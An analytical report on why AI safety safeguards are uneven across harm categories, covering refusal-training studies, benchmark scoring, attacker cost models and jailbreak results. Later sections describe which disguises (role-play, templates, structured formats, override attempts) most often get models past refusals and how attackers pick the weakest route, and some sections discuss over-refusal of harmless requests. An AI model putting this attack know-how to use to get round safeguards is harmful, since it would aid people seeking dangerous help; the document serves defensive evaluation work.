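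There is some direct evidence that developers loosen safeguards to avoid these refusals. Anthropic's August update is one case. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* also reports that OpenAI executives told staff models shouldn't refuse too often, because this would block health researchers. Both cases concern biology, where developers have the strongest reasons to be strict, so the pressure to loosen safeguards is probably greater for milder harms. However, no developer publishes how many legitimate requests it gets in each category, and without those numbers nobody can test whether the categories with the most legitimate requests that look harmful get the weakest filters.

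### Scoring both mistakes

A test that counts only harmful answers rewards a model for refusing everything. The Safety Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026, tries to avoid this by combining five tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index uses harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm. It averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, giving more weight to the first.

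As an illustration, suppose the score is a weighted average, with two-thirds of the weight on refusing harmful requests and one-third on answering harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores 67. A model that refuses every harmful request and answers 80% of the harmless ones scores 93, while one that answers every harmless request and refuses 80% of the harmful ones scores 87. Both mistakes lower the score, but answering harmful requests lowers it more. That makes sense for the harms in the index, such as weapons of mass destruction and child abuse, but would make less sense for legal advice.

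Artificial Analysis deliberately started its index with harms that almost everyone condemns. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context, but plans to add them later. This is sensible for a first version, but it adds to the imbalance in the meantime. A developer who wants a better score has no reason to work on the omitted harms, which company frameworks and SB 53 also mostly pass over. A single score can also hide uneven safeguards, since a very good result on one kind of harm can offset a poor one on another.

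### Is unequal protection reasonable?

Uneven protection is largely reasonable, because a developer has a limited number of experts and users will tolerate only so many refusals. It makes sense to concentrate safeguards where a failure would do the most harm. A successful biological attack could kill a huge number of people and could not be undone, whereas banks can refund some frauds and platforms can remove some false claims. Categories also differ in how much the model helps an attacker. Someone can write a scam email without AI, but Anthropic's tests found that Fable 5 could give a would-be bioweapon maker abilities they "could not find anywhere else". Refusing the scam request therefore protects people less than refusing the weapons request, even before counting the number of victims.

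The main objection is that common harms add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that weaker biology safeguards would create a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. That is an average of 100 deaths a year. If weak self-harm safeguards contributed to 200 deaths a year, they would be the bigger problem, even though no single case would be a catastrophe. Xie and colleagues similarly warn that failures on neglected topics such as self-harm can be as serious as failures on popular ones.

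This objection is right about how to compare harms, but it doesn't show which harm should take priority. Nobody knows the chance of a biological attack to within a factor of ten, and if it were 1 in 1,000, the average would be 1,000 deaths a year. Given that uncertainty, a cautious developer could reasonably keep biology as the top priority.

Developers can protect biology most strongly without leaving common harms badly protected, though. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the open models in the HarmBench comparison, did well in every category without refusing many harmless requests. SecureBio found that Google had raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous biology questions by almost 30% without making it refuse more of the harmless ones. Developers can evidently add some protection without blocking many more harmless requests. Putting the worst harms first is a good reason to filter fraud less strictly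 than weapons, but it doesn't justify a gap that a developer could close with little downside for anyone.

Strict biology safeguards also provide less safety than they seem to if an attacker can use another model. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones, and every open-weight model in its test refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions. A four-month delay may still matter a lot when each new generation is much more capable than the last. But the strictest filters mainly burden people who follow the rules, such as the researchers at the CDC, while a determined attacker can wait for the next open model and download it.

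## Does safety training in one category protect the others?

Safety training in one category largely protects the others. When researchers trained small models to refuse only one kind of harmful request, the models also refused most requests of other kinds, though usually less reliably than models trained on many kinds at once.

Experiments on what models learn mostly suggest that refusal training teaches a general disposition against harm, so examples about harassment also make a model less willing to help with weapons. The uneven protection that testers have measured looks like evidence for a different view, that a model learns each topic separately and harassment examples protect only against harassment. If that were true, a category that developers forgot would be unprotected, whereas a general disposition would make it about as safe as the rest.

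### Training on one kind of harm

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They taught Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, to follow instructions without giving it any safety examples. This "helpful-only" model gave harmful answers to 92% of the HarmBench requests. They then trained copies of it on 1,000 more examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half safe answers to harmful requests. Depending on the copy, the 500 safety examples covered many kinds of harm, only harassment, or only illegal acts.

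A larger model wrote the safe answers by criticising and rewriting harmful ones according to a list of ethical principles. The team used four lists, based on consequentialism (which judges acts by their outcomes), duty-based ethics, virtue ethics and obedience to humans. They trained separate copies for each list, making four broadly trained models and eight narrowly trained ones.

The narrow examples must not contain the harm being tested, so two AI judges checked 700 candidate harassment requests for chemical or biological content. The team removed the two requests they flagged. The judges also checked 700 requests about illegal acts for misinformation and found none. The table shows the share of harmful answers, as a simple average over the four lists of principles.

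| Requests about | No safety training | Harassment examples only | Illegal-acts examples only | Broad examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological harm | 97.6% | 39.3% | 9.0% | 10.1% |
| Cybercrime | 89.2% | 32.5% | 15.4% | 12.4% |
| Misinformation | 90.7% | 26.7% | 20.5% | 9.1% |
| Illegal activities | 93.2% | 16.4% | 9.7% | 6.7% |
| General harm | 95.6% | 9.5% | 8.3% | 3.1% |
| Harassment | 85.7% | 6.2% | 9.8% | 4.1% |

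Training on harassment examples cut the rate of harmful answers about chemical and biological topics from 97.6% to 39.3%, with a range of 31.9% to 44.3% across the four lists. Training on broad examples cut it to 10.1%, so the harassment examples achieved two-thirds of that reduction without covering the topic. For misinformation, examples about illegal acts achieved about 86% of the reduction from broad training. Gains this large would not occur if each category's safeguards were entirely separate. But attackers would still have more to exploit in the harassment-trained models, which gave harmful chemical and biological answers about four times as often as the broadly trained ones.

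The 9.0% figure for chemical and biological requests after training on illegal acts is weaker evidence of protection across categories than it looks. The team had screened the illegal-acts examples for misinformation but not for chemical or biological content, so some of them may have included it.

The harassment column also shows that a general effect can leave protection very uneven. Those models gave harmful answers to 6% of harassment requests but to about a third of cybercrime requests. One possible reason is that harassment requests usually express hostility towards someone, while a request about chemistry or hacking can read like an ordinary technical question. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't test what makes one harm "close" to another.

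How far protection spreads depends on the principles behind the safe answers as well as on which requests they answer. After harassment training, the models based on virtue ethics gave harmful answers to 9% of misinformation requests, compared with 52% for those based on obedience.

Del Pinal and colleagues call this spread "emergent alignment". They explain it with the persona selection model, a theory that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text and that later training selects one of them. If 500 harassment examples select a decent character, that character will also refuse to help with weapons. To check, the team asked the models about 360 statements on ethics. The model trained on harassment examples with consequentialist principles took the utilitarian side 84% of the time, up from 61% before safety training. The model trained on harassment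 examples with duty-based principles did so 35% of the time. The models clearly learned more than a list of banned topics, but these results are weaker evidence for a coherent character. The training answers gave their moral reasons, so a model could have picked up the style of argument from them.

There are several reasons not to lean too heavily on these results:

- The "chemical and biological" label is broad. The paper's own example is a request about buying party drugs, which is a long way from a weapon.
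- The requests were plain, with no jailbreak added.
- The tests included no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so some of the gain could be over-refusal. The 500 helpful examples should have limited this.
- The team screened only two pairs of categories, and the paper is inconsistent about the size of the held-out tests, giving 42 and 54 requests in one place and 100 each in another.

The model's starting point probably matters too. A model with no safety training has a lot of room for easy improvement. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL came from a model that already refused many requests, and its extra training helped only some categories. The first few hundred examples may teach a general habit of refusing, while later ones may mainly improve safety on the topics they cover. Nobody has tested this by following one model through both stages.

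### Removing the ability to answer

If different harms are related inside a model, damaging its ability to help with one should also damage its ability to help with others. Orgad, Wei and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), using three open models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

They first disabled each model's refusals and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests. They then scored every parameter by its contribution to those answers. The score starts from the loss, which is lower the more likely the model is to give a particular answer:

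L = −log p(answer | request)

A parameter with value W gets the score

I = W × ∂L/∂W

averaged over all the answers. The second factor is the gradient, or how fast the loss rises as the parameter increases. Setting the parameter to zero changes the loss by roughly −I, so a negative score marks a parameter that helps to produce harmful answers. If W is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, for example, the score is −0.1. Zeroing the parameter would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer about 10% less likely.

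Some high-scoring parameters also help the model follow harmless instructions, so the team scored the parameters again on such instructions, spared the ones that mattered most there, and set the rest of the top scorers to zero. This removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters, or at most about 80,000 out of 8 billion.

The team then attacked the altered models with requests from a different test set and rated the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (full and specific help). In the hardest test, which combined two attacks and disabled refusals, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35. The 14-billion-parameter model ended at 0.13 and the 32-billion-parameter model at 0.46. Against five other kinds of attack, scores fell by between 32% and more than 99%. Removing so few parameters had a large effect, but two of the three models could still give a fair amount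 of harmful help in the hardest test.

To find out whether harms share these parameters, the team repeated the process with one category at a time. When they used malware to find the parameters and privacy violations to test the result, they excluded requests that involved both harms from both steps. They compared five categories this way: malware, privacy violations, hate speech, physical harm and adult content. In almost every pair, removing parameters found with one harm substantially reduced harmful answers about the other. Removing parameters found with malware reduced harmful answers even about hate speech and adult content, which have little in common with malware.

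Three controls make it unlikely that the team had simply damaged the models:

- Removing a random set of parameters, with the same number and similar sizes in each part of the model, changed almost nothing.
- Removing the next-highest scorers reduced harmful answers less than removing the top ones.
- Removing parameters important for trivia questions reduced factual accuracy and harmful ability together, so the method can't cleanly cut out just any ability.

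After the alteration, the 8-billion-parameter model also refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2%. The two larger models mostly apologised and then answered.

An earlier version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. The later version's "shared across harm types" is a better description because the parameter sets for different harms overlap a good deal but are not identical. They hardly overlap with the set for trivia.

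Safety training seems to produce much of this separation. Orgad and colleagues compared models before and after it, allowing the removal to lower accuracy on trivia questions by at most 5 percentage points. They could cut harmful answers by 92% in the safety-trained Llama model but by only 48% in the original. In another model, OLMo 3 7B, with refusals disabled and a 10-point limit, they could cut harmful answers by 39% after the model had learned from example answers, and by 94% after the next stage, in which it learned to prefer good answers to bad ones. Del Pinal and colleagues trained only on example answers, so the protection that spread in their experiment was probably a habit of refusing, with little change to the model's underlying ability.

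After the removal, the models could still identify harmful requests and explain the danger, and the parameters for producing, refusing, recognising and explaining harm barely overlapped. A model could therefore produce all its harmful answers in much the same way without having a shared safeguard against them, and it could be much better at spotting some harmful requests than others.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

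In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied the internal activity that precedes a refusal in two open models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable concept, such as drugs or violence. For each of seven harm categories, the team picked 20 features that strongly affected refusal. All seven categories shared 7 of their 20 features in the smaller model and 10 in the larger one.

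Suppressing the common features produced far more harmful answers than suppressing category-specific features, even on requests from that category. This suggests that the last step before a refusal is mostly shared across categories. But the comparison held all other features fixed, which hid any indirect effect. When the team let the other features change in response, suppressing the category-specific features weakened the common ones by about half in both models. Suppressing random features weakened the common ones by 5% in the smaller model and 19% in the larger. Features for particular harms therefore seem to trigger a shared refusal response.

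The method somewhat favours this conclusion, because the team searched only among features that already resembled a general refusal signal. They also left out four of the eleven categories in their source because the models didn't refuse those requests reliably enough. That made sense for a study of refusal, but weak safeguards would be easiest to find in those four categories.

All eleven categories appear in the work of Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, which looked at recognition in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each category, the team wrote 100 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as a campaign advert that misleads voters and one that doesn't. The average difference in the model's internal activity between the two gives a harm signal v for that category. Pairs drawn from all the categories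 give a general harm signal g. The team then removed the general part from each category's signal:

r = v − (v · ĝ) ĝ

Here ĝ is g scaled to length 1. If v is (3, 4) and ĝ is (1, 0), the remainder r is (0, 4), which has no component in the direction of the general signal.

Park and colleagues gave a model a harmless instruction, added this remainder to the model's activity as it read, and asked it whether the instruction could cause harm. The remainders for hate and harassment and for adult content often changed the answer to yes. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and those for malware, fraud and the other categories had little or no effect. The categories ranked in nearly the same order in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

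Some harms therefore have their own warning signal in addition to the general one, while others depend mainly on the general one. This fits the HarmBench results, where harassment was the best-protected category and cybercrime one of the weakest. The match is only suggestive, because a weak malware-specific signal could also mean that the general signal already covers malware well. The study didn't treat chemical and biological weapons as a separate category, so it can't explain how well they are protected.

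Models don't always refuse what they judge to be harmful, either. In the Qwen model, the hate and harassment remainder raised judgements of harm by 61 percentage points but caused refusals only 1% of the time. The illegal-activity remainder raised judgements of harm by just 5 points but caused refusals 7% of the time. The ranking of categories by refusal also varied more between models, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. That may be partly why the weakest category differs between models.

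### Why protection can still be uneven

A model may use one refusal response for all harm categories but recognize each category separately, and some less reliably than others. A fire alarm with one siren and a detector in every room has the same weakness, because a kitchen fire won't set off the siren if the kitchen detector is poor. Such an arrangement in models would explain why measured protection varies between categories even though they share refusal machinery. This is an inference from studies that used different models and categories, and none of them tested the whole chain from recognition to refusal.

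The idea can also explain why some gaps appear only under attack. Suppose a model refuses when its warning signal reaches 10, and a biology request produces a signal of 16 while a chemistry request produces 12. The model refuses both when stated plainly. A jailbreak that lowers every signal by 4 leaves biology at 12 and chemistry at 8, so the model answers only the chemistry request. The numbers are invented, but the pattern matches FAR.AI's results for chemical requests.

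A jailbreak that completely shut down the shared response would work in every category. Yeo and colleagues found some sign of this when they compared disguised harmful requests with openly harmful versions. The common refusal features were 73% weaker in the smaller model and 40% weaker in the larger one when the disguise worked, but only 18% and 10% weaker when it failed. But most of FAR.AI's randomly built jailbreaks worked in just one domain, so jailbreaks probably weaken the response more often than they shut it down.

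It is uncertain whether these findings hold for the leading commercial models. The largest model in the four studies has 32 billion parameters, and Del Pinal and colleagues' main result comes from one with 7 billion. Orgad and colleagues found that harmful ability became easier to separate from other abilities as Qwen models grew from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and they suggest that it also becomes more shared between harms. If that trend continues, protection from safety training may spread further across categories in larger models, but that would be extrapolating far beyond the models studied.

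There is less reason to expect protection to spread between categories in the safety classifiers that commercial products also use. A model becomes safer if training on harassment examples also teaches it to refuse fraud, but a biology classifier that starts flagging fraud is making a mistake under its own policy, and its developer will probably train it to stop. This is mostly inference, although *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) provides a little evidence. WildGuard, a public safety classifier that shares its name with the prompt collection, missed none of the chemical and biological requests in one test. Further training on ordinary instructions made it miss more requests in 14 of 22 categories. The rise was 30 percentage points for malware and hacking but marginal for chemical and biological requests. The paper attributes the smaller rise to better coverage in the classifier's original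 training data.

A commercial model with a general disposition against harm could therefore still look uneven because of its filters. Testers who attack the finished product see only the combined result, so they can't tell how much of a gap comes from the model and how much from the filters.

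## When does switching pay the attacker?

Switching to a less defended harm category is worthwhile for an attacker when the better chance of success makes up for a less useful answer and any extra work. The attacker doesn't need to know whether the weakness comes from the model or its filters.

### Comparing the routes

A route is one way of trying to get harmful help, such as a direct request, a reframed request, a request for a different harm or a request to another model. Three quantities describe it:

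- p is the chance that one attempt gets an unsafe answer.
- v is the value of that answer to the attacker, where a full answer to the original request is worth 1.
- c is the cost of one attempt in the same units, including time, money and the risk of losing an account.

The average gain from one attempt is

G = p × v − c

Before counting effort or expense, a direct request that works 5% of the time and yields its full value of 1 is worth an average of 0.05 per attempt. A reframed request that works 40% of the time but keeps only half the value is worth 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20, or four times as much. With the other figures unchanged, the direct request becomes the better choice if reframing keeps less than one eighth of the value (0.40 × 0.125 = 0.05) or works less than 10% of the time (0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05). The direct request is also better if each reframed attempt takes over 0.15 more in effort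 or expense.

The comparison changes for an attacker who can keep trying until something works. If attempts are independent, the direct request takes 20 tries on average and the reframed one 2.5. If each try reduces the attacker's gain by c, the expected net gain is 1 − 20c for the direct request and 0.5 − 2.5c for the reframed one. The direct request is better when c is below about 0.03, reframing is better from there up to 0.2, and neither is worth trying above 0.2. So a patient attacker who loses almost nothing by retrying may do best by repeating the direct request. A developer who closes accounts after repeated refusals removes that option, though some of these attackers will turn to reframing instead of giving up.

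Research on terrorism uses much the same terms. *The Trade Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes defensive measures as raising the cost of an attack or lowering its chance of success. The cost corresponds to c and the chance of success to p.

### How much value survives

The value of the answer, v, is the hardest of the three to measure. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) defines one part of the loss as the share of a model's usefulness that jailbreaking removes. If a model normally gets 80% of test questions right and a jailbroken copy gets 60%, the tax is 25% and v is 0.75. The calculation includes only successful jailbreaks, so refusals don't count as bad answers.

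This tax is shrinking. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, but only 7.7% for the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort. Even the larger loss leaves far more than the one eighth of the value that would make reframing worthwhile in the example. The team, which works at Anthropic, advises developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse. The losses were larger on tests that needed more reasoning, so a long technical project might suffer more than these averages suggest.

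However, the tests kept the original question intact, so the jailbreak tax doesn't include what an attacker loses when reframing changes the question. That loss may well be larger than the tax. For example, the dishonest customer who wanted cash gets only a repaired television from a warranty claim.

An attacker who chooses a category by its success rate can also choose the wrong one. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, illegal activities had the lowest average rate of unsafe answers under attack among seven broad categories, at 18.27%, but the highest rate of violations that someone could readily act on, at 13.28%. An attacker who wanted usable instructions would therefore have done best by targeting illegal activities.

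With target substitution, v depends mostly on what the person wants. Someone who wants money may value two kinds of scam about equally, but neither is of any use to someone who wants to hurt a particular neighbour.

### Where a defender should spend

An attacker who knows the routes will take the one with the highest G, so work on any other route achieves nothing against that attacker. In the example, a developer should start with the reframed request, at 0.20. Once its value falls to 0.05, lowering it further is useless unless the direct request gets harder too. In general, the developer should aim to leave the attacker with several equally poor options by reducing the best one until it is no better than the next, then reducing both together, and continuing until resources run out.

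The political scientist Robert Powell worked out the theory behind this rule for governments facing terrorists. In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007), he analysed how a government should divide a limited budget between sites when the attacker responds to its choices. In *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009), he found that a defender who has to commit first should minimise the attacker's highest possible payoff.

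Azim and Abdallah (2024), in *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games*, give a version with two sites that is simple enough to solve by hand. The defender has a budget R and spends r of it on site 1 and the rest on site 2. A successful attack costs the defender 1 at site 1 and A at site 2. In their worked case, the chance of success at each site falls exponentially with spending there. The attacker sees the spending and picks the site with the larger expected loss, so the defender loses

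L = max(e^(−r), A × e^(−(R − r)))

As r rises, the first term falls and the second grows. The larger of the two is therefore smallest where they are equal, which happens at

r = (R − ln A) / 2

With a budget of 4 and a second site that is three times as valuable, the results are:

| Spending on sites 1 and 2 | Expected loss if the attacker picks site 1 | Expected loss if the attacker picks site 2 | What the defender loses |
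|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1.45 and 2.55 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0 and 4 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The best split equalises expected losses but leaves the attacker's success rates unequal, at 23% for site 1 and 8% for site 2. Uneven success rates across harm categories therefore don't prove that a developer has spent badly. But spending everything on the worse harm gives the worst result in the table, because the attacker switches to the other site.

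There is an exception when one harm is vastly worse. In this example, if site 2 were more than about 55 times as valuable as site 1, it would remain the attacker's better target even after the defender had spent the whole budget there, so spending everything on it would be right. A developer could use this argument to defend focusing almost exclusively on biological weapons, but it requires attackers to want the worst harm as much as the defender fears it. They do in Azim and Abdallah's model, where the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss, but most people who want help with a scam have no interest in a biological attack.

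Powell's 2007 paper covers four settings that help show where the theory fits AI models. The baseline treats sites as independent, so money spent on one does nothing to protect another. This fits refusal training poorly, because its effects spread between categories. The second setting adds measures that protect every site at once, such as border defence and intelligence. General refusal training and account monitoring are closer to these. The third combines deliberate threats, such as bioterrorism, with threats that don't respond to the defence, such as natural outbreaks of disease. A person in crisis who asks about self-harm isn't searching for the weakest filter, so a developer also has to protect people who will never switch. In the fourth, the defender is unsure which targets the attacker prefers, as every AI developer is.

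The biggest mismatch is that no single defender controls all the routes. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) found that a defender does better by allocating resources centrally than by leaving each location to decide for itself, but AI companies decide separately. If a developer cuts the attacker's gain from its own model's best route from 0.20 to 0.05, and a rival's model offers 0.12, the attacker can switch to the rival and still gain 0.12. Besides costing money, a stricter filter also refuses some harmless users.

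Bier and colleagues also found that a defender sometimes prefers to leave a location vulnerable, even when fixing it would be free, because the weak spot can draw attackers away from a target where they would do more harm. This is a weak argument for neglecting safeguards against fraud, since few scammers would otherwise be building weapons.

### Where the chain comparison fails

The economic theory of weakest links began with the voluntary provision of public goods. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered cases where the smallest contribution sets the level of protection for the whole community. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems, comparing them to a city wall whose defence depends on its lowest point.

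When a system is only as reliable as its weakest part, nobody gains by putting in more effort than the person who puts in the least. Varian showed that the person with the lowest benefit relative to cost therefore sets the level of effort for everyone. When people's costs differ, adding people makes the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high cost of effort.

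This theory describes competing AI companies better than it describes the harm categories inside one model, where a single developer makes all the decisions, but it fits even companies only loosely. It predicts that careful developers will relax their safeguards to match the most careless one, yet FAR.AI's prices for a jailbreak differed by a factor of at least 240. One likely reason is that a poorly guarded model may not be able to do what the attacker needs, so strict safeguards on the most capable model still deny the attacker something. Companies also have their own reputations to protect and legal risks to limit.

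The comparison to a chain fails more seriously for harm categories. A chain drops its load when any link breaks, but a gap in fraud protection is useless to someone who wants a weapon. For an attacker with a fixed aim, only the weakest route to that aim matters. A gap elsewhere becomes relevant only if the attacker can recast the request to fit it or would be content with the other harm.

Hirshleifer's theory has no attacker, but Varian added one in a short final section. He compared the two sides' ratios of the cost of effort to the potential gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender has to do only enough to keep the attacker from returning. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to work at full capacity and the attacks continue. A developer therefore only has to make every route not worth the effort to an attacker, even if the route remains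 possible. This is much easier against someone who wants quick money than against a well-funded group with a single goal.

### What happened after airports installed metal detectors

Some of the best-known evidence that attackers switch comes from airport security. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) uses quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to statistically model how different types of attack rose and fell together. It also tests whether the numbers shifted after a new policy.

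Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations increased. Stronger embassy defences led to fewer sieges but more assassinations in the long run. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders explained that terrorist groups economise on scarce resources much as firms do, so when one type of attack requires more resources, they move to similar types.

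Replacement attacks can be worse than the ones they replace. According to an article from the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that the shift from attacking facilities to attacking people may have reduced the number of incidents but increased the human cost. A count of blocked attacks would not show this, just as a count of refusals would not show that an attacker had moved to a more damaging request.

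Governments didn't install metal detectors at random, and other things that changed at the time could have affected the figures. A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures. It concluded that metal detectors reduce hijackings, but only that they may displace attackers to other methods. Displacement also wasn't universal in Enders and Sandler's data. Some types of attack rose and fell together, so a measure against one could reduce another.

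The comparison with AI works best for attackers with broad aims. A group that wants publicity or political concessions can get them from a hijacking or a kidnapping, and someone who wants money can choose among many frauds. The study is much weaker evidence about a person who wants one specific outcome. It also gives no reason to think the metal detectors were a mistake, since hijackings fell. The sensible response is to watch neighbouring categories after strengthening the safeguards on one.

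### One score for many categories

If a model gives unsafe answers to 1% of requests in each of three categories and 17% in a fourth, its average across the four categories is 5%. An attacker who is free to choose the category can get unsafe answers to 17% of requests, more than three times the average.

Averages from real tests can mislead even more. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found that 73.2% of answers were safe across ten subjects, but scores for individual models and subjects ranged from 8.7% to 100%. The six best models averaged above 83%, yet none of them responded safely to most requests about privacy and impersonation. These models are old, but an average can hide a weak subject in newer models too.

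One remedy is to report the spread alongside the average. *aiXamine* (2026) gives the difference between a model's best and worst category, which averaged 16.8 points in its tests of safety alignment. Another is to report the worst category on its own, which is the right figure for a flexible attacker who values all the results equally, but it is sensitive to chance. With 44 categories, 100 requests in each and a true unsafe rate of 5% everywhere, the worst category would show a rate of 10% or more about 70% of the time. Testers should therefore retest an apparent weak spot with new requests before concluding that it is real.

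Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose weighting each category by how often people ask about it:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence here means a category's share of real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content. Self-harm made up 0.05% of conversations in a public collection, and hateful content made up 0.14%. Multiplying each category's prevalence by the share of requests the model didn't refuse gives about 1 unsafe answer on self-harm and 7 on hate for every 100,000 queries. Although the refusal rates are similar, users would encounter unsafe answers on hate about six times as often as on self-harm.

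This weighting is useful for estimating how much harm a product does among its present users, which a developer needs to know when deciding where to help the most people. Yu and colleagues give the example of conversations about suicide attempts by American teenagers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time, but the estimated potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because many more teenagers use ChatGPT.

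For a deliberate attacker, the weighting can hide exactly what matters. If the category with the 17% rate receives only 1% of the harmful requests, and the other three share the rest, the weighted rate is

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 17% = 1.16%

Weighting by prevalence makes the model look more than four times as safe as the simple average does, but an attacker who targets the weak category still faces a rate of 17%. The share of harmful requests in each category also changes once people learn about a gap. If 40% of harmful requests moved to the weak category, the weighted rate would rise to 7.4% without any change in the model.

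Neither the weighted rate nor the worst-case rate accounts for how bad the answers are. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for their levels. They recommend combining likelihood with severity, which would help a developer rank harms from its own point of view. Predicting which harm category an attacker will target also requires estimating what each answer is worth to that attacker. A 17% success rate on something nobody wants is less of a problem than a 1% success rate on something a capable group wants badly.

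## What happens when the same request is presented as something else?

On average, models give more unsafe answers to a harmful request when someone presents it as something else. The increase is largest for the harms that models refuse most reliably when asked plainly. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the main test used an AI judge that often mistook safe answers for unsafe ones.

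### The same requests, plain and disguised

The broadest comparison comes from the jailbreak benchmark that MLCommons, an industry consortium for testing AI systems, published in October 2026. Maple and colleagues chose 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven harm categories. They tried them on eight open-weight models, first unaltered and then altered with known jailbreaks. Every attack was a single message. An AI judge marked each answer as safe or unsafe.

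The difference between the two rounds is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = safe-response rate for plain requests − safe-response rate for attacked requests

Overall, the models answered 88.92% of the plain requests safely and 81.35% of the attacked ones, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The table gives the unsafe answers for eight of the eleven categories.

| Harm category | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, attacked | Resilience gap (points) |
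|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
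| All eleven categories | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

With plain requests, the weakest category had 13 times the unsafe rate of the strongest, compared with only about 1.5 times under attack. Sexual content went from weakest to seventh weakest, and intellectual property became the weakest. Across all eleven categories, the correlation between the plain and attacked rates was about 0.5, so a test with plain requests is a poor guide to which category will be weakest under attack.

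The large gaps for violent crimes and weapons follow almost automatically from this narrowing. If every category had the same attacked rate, the one with the lowest plain rate would always have the largest gap. Maple and colleagues add that a jailbreak has more refusals to undo in a category where refusals are common.

These rates can be used in the earlier comparison of routes, where the average gain before costs is the chance of success times the value of the answer. For someone who wants help with a violent crime, a disguised request has a higher average gain than a plain one if the answer keeps more than 9% of its value (1.56 ÷ 16.67). For a privacy violation, the answer has to keep more than 86% (17.71 ÷ 20.60). Disguising requests also makes target substitution less attractive. Switching from violent crime to the weakest-defended category raises the average gain if the new aim is worth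 at least 8% as much to the attacker when requests are plain, or 74% as much when they are disguised.

The kind of disguise made more difference than the kind of harm. Attacks based on role-play and templates got unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and those that put the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, small changes to the text and direct attempts to override the rules succeeded 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, only slightly more often than plain requests, at 11.08%. Maple and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak works better when it gives the request a legitimate-looking setting or a fixed form to fill in than when it only changes how the text looks.

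Some encoding attacks may have had low success rates because the models couldn't read the altered text, as happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. If so, mismatched generalization implies that the same attacks could succeed more often on more capable models.

### Models that got safer under attack

The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models and roughly zero for the five larger ones. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones. MLCommons tested 39 models in an earlier release of the benchmark and found that none kept its safety rating under attack, but that release used different models, requests, attacks and judges.

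Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative gaps and can't yet choose between them. The larger models may have recognised well-known jailbreaks and refused anything that looked like one. They may have failed to follow the altered request, or the judge may have misread their answers.

But a negative gap is not good evidence that a model is secure. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the three, almost every time with low-skill attacks. The most likely reason for the contrast is that they used different attacks, though their requests and scoring also differed.

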